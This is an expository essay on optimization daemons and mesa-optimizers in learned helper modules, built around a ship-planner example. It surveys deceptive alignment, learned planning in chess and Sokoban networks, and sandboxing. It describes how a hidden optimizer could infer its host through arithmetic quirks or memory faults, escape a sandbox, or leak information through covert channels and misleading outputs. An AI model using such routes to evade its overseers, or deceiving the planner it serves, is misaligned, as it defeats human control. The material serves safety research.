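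The engineers who proved noninterference for a machine without a clock similarly overlooked a route. But they cared about the real ship and could repair their model once someone pointed out the mistake. An agent with a platonic goal could learn about the faulty memory and still have no reason to act, because it cares only about the score in the model.

Taylor acknowledged that platonic goals have problems even without daemons. Efficient reasoning about mathematics usually involves some learning from experience, as in a logical inductor, and a system that learns this way might discover hardware faults. If the argument about daemons is right, some of the resulting failures would be adversarial, because a daemon would flip bits on purpose instead of at random.

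Taylor tentatively suggested giving the agent a general motive to have little impact on anything. This might cover the physical world even if the designers can't specify it in the agent's goal. The motive would restrain the agent's own plans, but it would restrain a daemon only if the agent counted the daemon's effects as its own and looked for them in the right place. An agent whose model contains no memory chips would need some other way to notice that one of its subagents was flipping bits in them.

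## Learned helper modules that may run their own search

In Taylor's rocket example, agent A knows that it is consulting another agent, but an engineer who trains a helper module may not know whether the module contains an agent, because training produces millions of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand.

Suppose the ship's planner uses a trained stowage module. The module takes a list of containers and returns a loading plan, which the planner passes to the crane crew. The plan is the module's stated output, and nothing about the module should affect the ship's route. The company trained it by rewarding plans that need few crane moves. The module may have learned rules of thumb, such as putting heavy containers at the bottom, or it may compare many arrangements each time it runs and return the best.

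### How training can produce an optimizer

The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches using an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network. The paper calls training the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. A trained network that also searches is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

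A network can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching. Similarly, a stowage module could return excellent plans by applying fixed rules.

Hubinger and colleagues also warn that "mesa-optimizer" means a whole network that performs search, not a small agent hiding inside one. They hoped the term would replace "daemon", which they thought made people picture something human. For the ship's planner, however, the whole stowage network is only one part of a larger system, so a mesa-optimizer in their sense would still be an optimizer inside a subcomputation.

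Training might favour a module that searches because new problems keep arriving. Demski and Garrabrant point out that much practical optimization finds something that can search for solutions rather than finding a solution directly. If the containers are different every day, a general method of comparing arrangements may score better than any fixed set of rules.

Training selects the module using the base objective, but once training ends, only the mesa-objective guides the module's search. The two objectives can differ even if they agree on every training example. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate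 skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

The stowage module's objective could be similarly ambiguous. Suppose every training voyage had a single destination. The crew there unloads each container once no matter how the containers are stacked, so unloading adds the same number of crane moves to every plan. "Fewest moves while loading" and "fewest moves over the whole voyage" then rank all plans identically. On a voyage with several ports, the crew must lift some containers out of the way to reach others, and the number of extra lifts depends on the order of the ports. A module that had learned the whole-voyage objective would score better if the planner chose an order that suited the stack.

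### Searching, caring about the route and knowing about the planner

The worry that a helper module will look for covert influence combines three claims, which answer the first three of the four questions:

- The module searches.
- It has a goal about something outside its task.
- It models the agent that runs it.

A module would search for ways to change the route only if it could search, preferred some routes to others, and represented the planner's habits. It could search without preferring any route, as it would if it cared only about moves while loading. It could prefer some routes and still take the order of the ports as given, much as someone packs for rain without trying to change the weather. It could also represent the planner's habits, perhaps because they left traces in the training data, without preferring any route to another.

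Whether a module's inner goal matches its training goal is a separate question from whether it has a reason to influence things outside its task. The agent that goes to red things has the wrong goal, but that goal concerns only things in the maze, so the mismatch gives it no reason to influence whoever runs the maze. Conversely, the company might train the stowage module on voyages with several ports and reward it for few moves overall. A module that learned exactly this goal would have a reason to influence the route, much as the fuel predictor could lower its loss by causing shortages.

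Demski and Garrabrant write that an optimizer that arises by accident will have an instrumental incentive to look as though it shares the outer system's goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the result deceptive alignment, meaning that the network pursues the training objective only as a means to something else. This assumes a good deal about the network, namely that it represents the process that selects it and has goals that concern what happens after selection.

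Evidence that a module searches may settle little about whether it would seek covert influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer gives the stowage module a 50% chance of searching, a 5% chance of having a goal that depends on the route if it searches, and a 20% chance of modelling the planner if both are true. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.5%. Proof that the module searches would raise this only to 1%, unless the kind of search also revealed something about the module's goal or knowledge.

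### Look-ahead in a chess network

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had a clear example of a network that learned to plan without its designers building planning in. Researchers have since looked for one in games, where they know what a good search would compute.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine explores future positions with a hand-written search, but the researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass through 15 layers. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could examine what information it stored at each square.

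They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version failed. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly to change the network's preferred move. Then they ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the network's numbers for one square at one layer with those from the run on the altered board. If the network's confidence in the right move fell, that square had held information the network needed.

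The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's numbers at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Doing the same to the most important of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A simple classifier could also identify that later move from the network's numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from a network with random settings.

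This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues distinguished it from search. They examined one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also picked difficult puzzles, and noted that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. The training favoured it too, because the network learned to match the results of the engine's hand-written search.

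Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up the missing comparison using 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh move of a sequence (counting both sides), though the seventh was hard to decode. The effects varied widely with the type of position. The square of the fifth move mattered a lot in some patterns of captures and hardly at all in others. The network may therefore have a collection of look-ahead methods for particular situations instead of one general search.

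The closest thing to a negative result is that the network can find the right move through look-ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would choose at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles that some intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong, compared with 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters and that the network solved. Signs of look-ahead were still present in the failures, and in 97% of them the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher. But the late layers favoured safe play, and in 68% of cases they replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

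This means that if the ship's engineers found a search inside the stowage module, they couldn't conclude that the search decides the loading plan. They also couldn't rule out a capability by watching the plans, since the module might compute something that rarely reaches its output.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

Stronger evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a small recurrent network, which feeds its earlier state back into its next calculation. It learns to play from rewards alone, without being given a model of how the boxes move.

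In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation in the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard, under which a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained classifiers to read from the agent's network which way the agent would later enter each square or push a box off it. Together, these readings traced paths from boxes to targets. The paths improved when they made the agent wait five steps before moving, and some changed course after running into an obstacle.

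To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's numbers to represent the long route. Altering the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random alterations of a similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from looking at examples.

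Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that 59 of the 96 channels holding the network's state store planned movements. The network starts path fragments at boxes and targets and extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Wiping the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which cut it by 41.3%.

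Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They also found that the inner values differ from the training reward. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the path channels do not depend on path length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because a shorter chain of extensions connects first. The researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two paths.

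Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that scores its options against an objective represented inside it. This network doesn't clearly fit that definition, because its preference for short paths comes from the timing of the calculation and not from any score. But it does build alternative plans, reject some and act on the one that remains, which is close enough to count as search in a helper module.

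### Why planning within a task says little about the rest

None of these experiments is evidence that a network has a goal outside its task or has a model of whoever runs it. The Sokoban network receives a picture of a level and returns a direction to move. Its plans are paths on a board, and its training gave it no information about the computer or the experimenters. The chess network receives a position and returns preferences among legal moves. Either network could be part of a ship's planner without having its own goal about the route.

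They could still affect the route by accident. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network often moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a plan. Training encouraged this because the extra computation helps the network solve levels. If the stowage module learned a similar habit and the planner had to wait for it, the planner would have less time to compare routes. The module would be taking the extra time to make better loading plans, so its effect on the route would be accidental leakage.

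A module built from a large language model would be a harder case. Such a model learns from text about computers, schedules and shipping, so it could represent the planner without much further learning. Even if it did, the engineers would still have to determine what, if anything, the module was searching for. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not resolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason also optimize a goal internally.

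### Whether the smallest circuit can contain a daemon

Reasoning about the planner takes computation that the loading task doesn't need, so one possible remedy is to choose the smallest or fastest module that does the job, leaving no spare computation for a daemon. Paul Christiano's *Open question* is about the theoretical version of this remedy, which uses the smallest Boolean circuit for a task. A Boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates wired together without loops.

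Intuitively, the smallest circuit for a task can't contain a daemon, because removing the daemon's reasoning about whether to cooperate would make the circuit smaller. This is hard to prove. The natural proof would give a recipe for turning any daemon into a smaller circuit for the same task. But someone could scramble a circuit cryptographically so that no efficient procedure can separate the useful work from the rest. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show that it does without an efficient way of finding it. Engineers with a scrambled stowage module might likewise know that a clean version exists but be unable to extract it.

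Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the smallest circuit can misbehave. He assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by searching for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then running it, and that on at least one of these tasks the policy it finds is deceptive. He then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the combined task is the same circuit, so the smallest circuit for a single task sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

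The circuit as a whole is under pressure to be small, but it doesn't have to favor small policies in its own search. For example, a stowage module that serves many types of ship might be smallest if it learned each ship's peculiarities from recent loads. The quickest way to learn them might lead it to a policy that is neither small nor safe.

A commenter pointed out that the step from many tasks to one would work for any property a circuit might have on one of the tasks, not just deception or search. The argument therefore depends entirely on its premises, and another commenter doubted the first premise. If a circuit can search for a good policy, a smaller one could perhaps have the policy written in and need no search. Hubinger replied that such a circuit would have to grow as tasks multiply, whereas a learning procedure stays the same size. A table covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no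 inputs needs about a million entries, and one covering 40 inputs needs about a trillion. The commenter agreed that a plain table would do worse than learning, but still expected a set of good direct heuristics to do better.

*Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) makes a related case for fast programs. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so trying all 2^n possible answers adds n bits, the same as writing an n-bit answer into the program. If intelligence consists of search, and any shortcut takes as many bits to describe as it saves, then a program that searches intelligently is never more likely under this prior than one that contains the answer.

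The post itself calls this argument "very fake", and a commenter gave a counterexample to the assumption. Take 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1. Trying every combination counts as 100 bits. Eliminating the unknowns one at a time takes roughly a million steps, which counts as about 20 bits, plus the length of the program, which hardly grows with the number of equations. For large systems, a program that computes the answer therefore needs far fewer bits than one that stores it. This shows that a clever method can need few bits, but it doesn't show that such a method would have goals, and nobody worries that solving linear equations will produce a daemon.

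Even a favourable answer to Christiano's question would be of limited use to the company, because training doesn't find the smallest circuit. Christiano noted that almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simple programs as well as efficient ones, for instance by reusing weights in many places. The Sokoban network reuses weights this way and applies, at every square, the same small rules for extending a path.

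### Why a learned module might stay passive

Some people doubt that a learned model of the world could be a daemon. They see the model as a passive data structure, a huge collection of concepts and rules for getting from one to another. A known learning algorithm edits it, and another known algorithm consults it. If the system misbehaves, the cause is an algorithm that somebody wrote, not a separate agent. This view assumes that nobody searches for new learning algorithms, so only the contents of the model are hard to interpret.

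This is persuasive if the consulting algorithm only looks things up, as the planner might look up the depth of a harbour, but less so if it is a neural network, whose contents are also instructions for a calculation. The chess and Sokoban networks had fixed designs and known training methods, yet they learned to look ahead and plan. Knowing the learning algorithm was not enough to know what the learned part would do. The passive view could still be right about the danger, because planning a chess move doesn't require wanting anything outside chess.

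The brain's visual system is a more concrete example, and a commenter on Taylor's post cited it as free of sophisticated daemons. *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* offers a reason, though a later note warns that its author may not stand by all of it. If the brain rewarded early visual processing for producing beautiful ocean scenes, that processing would learn to detect oceans everywhere. Training it to predict what comes next avoids this error.

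The same reasoning supports rewarding the stowage module only for something it can't improve by changing the route. But the comparison with the visual system is probably too favourable to apply to every helper module. A module that advises on long-term plans might need to represent how the rest of the agent makes decisions, whereas early vision has little need to represent how the rest of the brain does.

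### Arbital's four conditions

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* recommends that at least one of four conditions hold wherever a system applies optimization pressure. The evidence from games can be used to test these conditions.

The optimization pressure could be knowably and reliably too weak to create a daemon. The article says this seemed true of all systems at the time, except for the word "knowably". We can no longer safely assume that the pressure is too weak to produce search. Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent on 250 million moves, modest by current standards, and its plans appeared within the first fifth of training. Researchers discovered the planning by examining finished networks, and no theory had predicted how much training it would take. No one knows whether similar pressure could produce a goal outside the task, so an engineer can't claim to know that the pressure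 is too weak for that either.

Another way is to restrict the search to certain kinds of modules, such as the article's small networks with three layers and no loops. The details of the restriction matter. The Sokoban network also has three main layers, but it runs them three times per move and carries its state forward to the next move, so it can build a plan over many rounds. Forbidding loops alone wouldn't be enough, because the chess network has none and still looks ahead using 15 layers. The company could make the stowage module so shallow that it can only apply rules, but it would probably get worse loading plans. A restriction that would harm performance less is to keep everything about the planner, the ports and the clock out of the module's training and inputs. This wouldn't prevent search, but the module would have difficulty learning what covert influence requires.

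The third condition is that the system understands optimization well enough to avoid creating other reasoners. This needs a dependable test for them, and according to the article, a rule against one type of daemon may lead the search to the nearest type that the rule doesn't cover. Existing tests are far from dependable, even on networks that nothing has scrambled. Observing behaviour isn't enough, because whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. Several groups spent years examining the structure of the small Sokoban network, and Taufeeque and colleagues still found no clear pattern in 21 of its 96 channels. They also found that earlier classifiers had partly relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

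Finally, the system could create only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. If the planner seeks a limited result, has little impact on other things and obeys a shutdown button, every subagent must do the same. This would prevent the conflict in Demski and Garrabrant's example, where an agent that wants to save the world creates a subagent to make money, and the subagent proposes plans that make more money by destroying the world. But training doesn't reliably pass on a whole goal. Even in Sokoban, the penalty for each step was missing from the network's inner values.

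A stowage module that shares the planner's goals also has preferences about the route. If it detected that the planner was about to make a mistake, it would have a reason to correct it by any means available, including running more slowly or giving the planner a misleading loading plan. Shared goals can limit the harm, since the voyage might well be better as a result, but the planner still can't ignore the module.

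## An optimizer inside a deterministic sandbox

The ship's engineers may be unable to tell whether the stowage module runs a search or what its objective is, but they can control what information reaches it. An optimizer with no information about the planner can't plan to influence it. In December 2022, davidad (the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple) argued in a forum post, *Side-channels*, that engineers can keep such information out more reliably than people assume.

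A side channel carries information through a physical effect of a computation, such as its timing or power use. A common piece of security advice is that side channels are inevitable. According to the post, this is true of information leaving a computer, but not of information entering a computation.

### Why information gets out more easily than it gets in

Someone who wants to know what a computer is doing can use any of its physical effects. They can time it, listen to it with a microphone or measure its magnetic field. Keeping them at a distance only partly prevents this, because anyone who receives the computer's outputs can also see when they arrive. An outsider can also change the computation, for example by opening the case and attaching electrodes to the memory.

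An optimizer inside a computation has none of these instruments. If the computation is a deterministic function, its inputs settle everything that happens in it. Let u stand for the inputs, including the program itself, and let w stand for everything else in the world, such as the weather, the planner's plans and the make of the computer. If the machine computes correctly, then every step g of the computation satisfies

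g(u, w) = g(u, w′) for all w and w′.

This is noninterference in the opposite direction, since it guarantees that nothing about the planner changes the subcomputation. If another ship, or another universe, ran the same program on the same inputs, the optimizer would go through the same steps, so it can't tell which ship or universe it is in.

| Position | What it can learn about the other side | How it can influence the other side |
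|---|---|---|
| Outside the computation | Whatever timing, sound, heat and magnetic fields reveal | Any physical means, including tampering with the machine |
| Inside a correctly computed deterministic function | Only what the inputs imply | The output, and how much work the function takes |

Davidad doubted that the optimizer could even be sure that whoever is running it has a lot of computing power. It could perform a calculation that seems to require an enormous amount of computation, but people can rarely prove that such a calculation has no shortcut, and whoever runs the program might replace the calculation with a made-up result.

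### What the inputs must not reveal

According to the argument, the optimizer can get information only from its inputs, so davidad required that the inputs be uninformative and that the sandbox (the restricted environment in which the program runs) enforce determinism. The sandbox must provide no clock, network access, randomness or other source of variation, and its memory must correct errors.

To count as uninformative, the inputs should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms follow different laws. We can put this in terms of probability. When the optimizer sees the inputs u, its relative belief in two possible outside worlds changes by the factor

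P(u | w₁) / P(u | w₂).

If the inputs are equally likely in both worlds, the factor is 1 and the inputs give the optimizer no evidence about which world it is in. But suppose the stowage module's container list includes loading times that never go past 23:59. If only one in a thousand conceivable civilizations divides its day this way, that detail gives the module about 10 bits of information about who built it.

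A program that learns Go by playing against itself nearly meets the condition, since it receives only the rules and its own games. In davidad's view, this may be why people tend to feel that even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, wouldn't kill anyone. Games have limited engineering value, so davidad also suggests a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with randomly shaped objects, which would be more useful but somewhat riskier. Large collections of web text and video don't come close to meeting the condition.

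Training scores are inputs too. Determinism isolates each run from the outside world, but the company's monthly copying could still pass information about storms into the test routine between runs.

### Clues in the arithmetic

A commenter objected that even deterministic code can contain clues about the machine. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16. A program that adds 10^16, 1, −10^16 and 1 in that order gets 1, although the exact answer is 2. If one processor adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, their totals add up to 0. An optimizer that examined enough sums like this could work out how the machine divides its work, and the commenter thought it might learn enough to guess where the machine was vulnerable.

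This doesn't contradict the formula, because the rounding rules and the order of addition are part of the function. Anyone who ran the same function on other hardware would have to reproduce them. The clues come from the program's definition, so the inputs were more informative than they looked.

How much such clues reveal depends on how unusual our computers are. According to davidad, binary arithmetic is so natural that many civilizations would adopt it. He would have been slightly more concerned if computers still used ten-digit decimal numbers, as the early computer ENIAC did. The commenter replied that every detail of the number format adds a few bits of information, including how many digits it keeps, how it handles infinity and whether it has a negative zero. One disputed detail was the special treatment of extremely small numbers. Davidad expected at least 10% of alien computers to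 share it, and if he is right, it carries at most 3.3 bits.

These small amounts add up. If six details of the arithmetic carry 3 bits each, their combined 18 bits would narrow a million equally plausible computer designs to about four. If nearly every civilization uses the same design, as the commenter pointed out, an optimizer would need very little information to attack the machine.

However, all of these clues are about the machine. An optimizer can't learn about gales, planners or human psychology from a rounding error, and the post claimed that engineers can keep a task-specific AI ignorant of facts like these. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim. But the ship's engineers have another reason to worry, because an optimizer that knew enough about the machine to break out of its sandbox could then read the planner's files.

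### Parallel processors and improvised clocks

Another commenter, v redex, doubted that anyone could build such a sandbox, because modern processors leak so much information. When davidad answered that these leaks go outward, v redex pointed to Spectre, a class of processor flaws that can let a program inside a sandbox read data from outside it. A processor saves time by guessing what a program will do next and starting early. If the guess is wrong, the processor cancels the work, but the cancelled work can leave traces that affect the speed of later steps. In reply, davidad argued that a program can't detect these traces without a clock or something that can serve as one, and that a deterministic sandbox provides neither.

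Parallel processing can accidentally provide a clock. Suppose three processors hold the numbers 10^16, −10^16 and 1, and the machine adds each number to a running total as it arrives. The total is 1 if the 1 arrives last and 0 otherwise. The total therefore gives the program some information about which processor was slowest, which may depend on the temperature or on what the planner is doing on the same machine.

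Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition, but the processors have to wait for one another. If seven processors finish a step in 10 milliseconds and the eighth takes 12, the seven are idle for a sixth of the time. Some training methods avoid the wait by letting each processor update shared numbers whenever it is ready. davidad said that developers of very large models had already abandoned such methods to make communication between processors more efficient, so enforcing determinism would not noticeably reduce performance. He gave no measurements to support this.

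Blockchains show that full determinism is practical for at least some software. Thousands of computers may run the same smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, and they must all get the same result or the network can't agree on what happened. The ship's engineers could likewise run the stowage module on two machines of different makes and compare its entire memory after each step. Any difference would show that something other than the inputs had affected the computation. The comparison wouldn't detect an outside influence that affected both machines identically.

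Another reply called davidad's argument somewhat circular. If nothing in a computation varies with the outside world, then of course it can't learn about that world, but engineers still have to build such a computation on imperfect processors. Any physical effect that depends on speed might serve as a crude clock, even if the sandbox doesn't provide one. The commenter thought it would be much easier to build a processor without flaws than to prove a program safe on a flawed one, although proving that memory chips work correctly would also be hard.

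The objection is sound, and the engineers who left the clock out of their model had the same problem. The engineers can still use the argument to decide where to look, because any information about the present state of the outside world must come through the inputs or through a failure of determinism.

### Memory faults

Hardware faults could also let information into the sandbox, and one exploitable flaw would be enough. A third commenter noted that cosmic rays, heat and design flaws can all change values in a computer, and that error correction makes such faults rarer without eliminating them.

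In reply, davidad cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. He compared this with the 1 to 3 million device-hours needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Multiplying the rate by the device-hours gives an expected number of faults between 0.0002 (0.2 × 1 million / 1 billion) and 0.06 (20 × 3 million / 1 billion). Even at the highest estimate, there is about a 94% chance that the whole run has no faults.

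Larger runs change this. Suppose a company uses 200,000 processors for 100 days, which comes to 480 million device-hours.

| Training run | Device-hours | Expected faults at the lowest rate | Expected faults at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, low estimate | 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3, high estimate | 3 million | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| 200,000 processors for 100 days | 480 million | 0.1 | 10 |

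It is also unclear whether a "device" in davidad's comparison is a processor or a single memory chip. If the rate applies to each memory chip, and every processor has 40 of them, the large run would have between 4 and 400 faults, so engineers can't assume that a large run will be free of faults.

But random faults tell an optimizer almost nothing useful. Specifying which of 10^15 bits has flipped takes about 50 bits, but those bits only describe where a particle happened to strike. The fault is evidence about the outside world only if some possible worlds make it more likely than others do. For example, cosmic rays are more intense at high altitude. Suppose the large run would have 10 faults on average if the computer were on a mountain and 5 if it were at sea level. If the optimizer counted exactly 10 faults, this would favour the mountain by a factor of

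2^10 × e^(−5) ≈ 6.9,

or about 2.8 bits. If the averages were 0.2 and 0.1, a single fault would favour the mountain by a factor of only 1.8. The optimizer would also have to notice the faults, perhaps by repeating its calculations, and would need to know already that there are such things as cosmic rays and mountains. After all that, it would still know nothing about the ship.

This reasoning covers only faults that occur by chance. Some programs can cause faults through the way they use memory, and the results may depend on the machine's speed and design. Someone outside the sandbox could also cause faults deliberately to send the optimizer a message. The low rate of natural faults is not evidence that either of these kinds of fault is rare.

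A fault can also do harm without giving anyone information. Davidad thinks the worst case would be a flip in the sign of an optimizer's goal, which would make it pursue what it previously avoided. If 10 faults fell at random among 10^15 bits, the chance of hitting any particular bit would be about 1 in 100 trillion.

### Acting through outputs or through the machine

Determinism limits what an optimizer can learn, but the optimizer can still choose what to output. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical guarantees for learning systems, distinguishes two kinds of daemon by how they exert influence. A Cartesian daemon works through the system's legitimate outputs, while the computation runs as its designers' model describes. A non-Cartesian daemon violates that model by exploiting the computation's physical side effects or by hacking the system from inside. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*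 (2021), Demski calls a daemon Cartesian if it obeys the system's intended rules for input and output, and non-Cartesian if it breaks them.

The simulated agents who gave a false gale forecast are Cartesian daemons, because they acted through the predictor's stated output. If an optimizer in the test routine ran slowly on purpose, it would be a non-Cartesian daemon. Kosoy notes that one subagent could use both means, so it may be clearer to apply the terms to attacks than to subagents.

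Kosoy suggests that homomorphic encryption could in theory eliminate non-Cartesian daemons. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The optimizer's numbers would appear in physical memory only in scrambled form, so it couldn't choose which bits to write there or what signal to send by writing them. The encryption would have to withstand quantum computers, and the optimizer must not have access to any more powerful physical process. The main drawback is the extra computation, and *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) calls the technique extremely inefficient.

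A less demanding alternative might be to build a detailed model of the software, the hardware and its immediate surroundings, then prove that nothing inside can hack the system and that very little information can leave except through the proper outputs. Kosoy thinks reducing this leakage to zero is probably physically impossible. The proof would therefore also need an argument that daemons can't succeed using the little that remains, which depends on how much harm a few bits can do.

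Neither approach restrains a Cartesian daemon, because it acts through the system's outputs, which are meant to leave the sandbox. Against such daemons, Kosoy relies on guarantees about the whole system's performance. In one design, the system hands control to a human adviser when its hypotheses disagree about something important. If one hypothesis gave a 1% chance of a gale and another gave 99%, the planner would let the captain choose the route. It could then reject the hostile hypothesis if the captain did something to which that hypothesis had assigned a low probability. Kosoy acknowledges that the attack might still succeed if the hostile hypothesis started with a far higher probability than the others.

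Byrnes thinks the intended outputs are the harder part of the problem. He doubts that anyone could prove such a guarantee for a very capable system without first dealing directly with what the system's parts are optimizing for.

### What an ignorant optimizer can still do

Ignorance mainly limits how well an optimizer can choose which of the planner's decisions to influence. If it had no information about which ones mattered, it would cause no more loss on average than a random leak.

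Even in a perfect sandbox, a test routine that plays chess against itself would still take time from the planner, so the engineers have to give it a fixed time slot whether or not it contains an optimizer. The routine might even take more time than an ordinary program, because computing longer improves its chess. Its lack of information about the machine would not restrain it, just as a lack of interest in the machine did not restrain the agent with purely mathematical goals in Taylor's argument.

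An optimizer might also learn something about the outside by reasoning alone. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, proposes the name "metacosmology" for the study of which simple laws of nature produce intelligent life, what such beings would want and what resources they would have. An optimizer that was good at this could guess who might be running it, even if its inputs contained no information about them. Christiano's simulated agents reason this way about the users of the Solomonoff prior from inside a purely mathematical function, so determinism wouldn't stop them. Kosoy suggests that designers might give an AI an "atheist prior" that rules out being in a simulation, but thinks this could be very difficult in practice.

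Reasoning of this kind gives only probabilities over many possible outside worlds. An optimizer might use it to infer that planners probably exist somewhere, but that is much less than knowing that this planner will choose the usual route unless the chance of a gale is above 30%.

Engineers can't withhold information about the outside world from a world model in this way, because its purpose is to represent that world. If they gave the weather model only inputs that were equally likely in a universe with different physics, it couldn't forecast gales. They can still withhold some things, such as the list of candidate routes and the 30% threshold, and a deterministic sandbox would prevent the model from detecting how busy the planner is. But useful data often reveals more than anyone intended. If ships collect the weather readings, the positions of those readings show the shipping lanes, and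 gaps in the data may show which storms captains avoid. The fuel predictor needs even more information, because it can't forecast shortages accurately unless it represents how captains respond to its forecasts. An optimizer could use that same information to manipulate the captains.

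## A confined program that chooses what to leak

Kosoy suspects that some leakage from a physical computer is unavoidable. If so, safety depends on how much harm the bits that still leak can do. Security researchers have dealt with leftover leakage since 1973, when Lampson asked how a customer can use someone else's program without its owner learning the customer's data.

Suppose the shipping company uses an outside firm's program to prepare its tax return. The program has to read the company's accounts, and the firm has to see the bill, so the program can pass information to the firm through the amount on the bill. If every amount from $100.00 to $109.99 would look plausible, the program can choose among 1,000 amounts and so send about 10 bits.

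Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, but hiding data in it is still a covert route, because it misuses a stated output. He also pointed out that bad work is easier to deal with than a leak. A wrong tax return gives the company evidence for a refund claim, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

### Removing a channel or narrowing it

Lampson's main remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into a channel. The company would work out its own bill from the firm's published prices, and the firm could accept or refuse it. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's effects match what the customer specifies, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. The ship's engineers used the same method when they gave the test routine a fixed ten seconds.

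Because this can take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested limiting the channels' capacity instead for customers who can accept some leakage. Restricting the form of the bill has a similar effect. If the firm bills only in whole dollars, ten plausible amounts remain, and the bill can carry 3.3 bits.

Noise also reduces capacity. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, worked out what it costs in a database where an update goes through only if every user agrees. A user with access to secrets can signal to one without access by agreeing or refusing. If the system makes users refuse at random, the signal becomes harder to read, but honest updates fail more often too. With 15 users, the figures are:

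| Chance that each user refuses at random | Capacity per attempt | Average attempts per honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 5 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

Moskowitz and Kang also showed that a low capacity can be misleading, because capacity usually means a long-run rate. A channel might take one second to send its first bit, two seconds for the second, four for the third, and so on. Its long-run rate, and therefore its capacity, is zero, but it sends four bits without error in the first 15 seconds. If the company's secret is only four bits long, that is enough to leak all of it. They proposed that designers also specify how many bits a system may leak, how accurately and in how much time.

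### Spending the last bit on the worst fact

In a conceptual preprint from June 2026, Schroeder de Witt asks how Lampson's problem changes when the program and its owner can both reason. The preprint reports no experiments.

In his version, the customer can't compute the bill, only check that it is roughly plausible. She can still limit the total leak to the capacity of one bill times the number of bills. For example, twelve monthly bills in whole dollars carry at most 40 bits.

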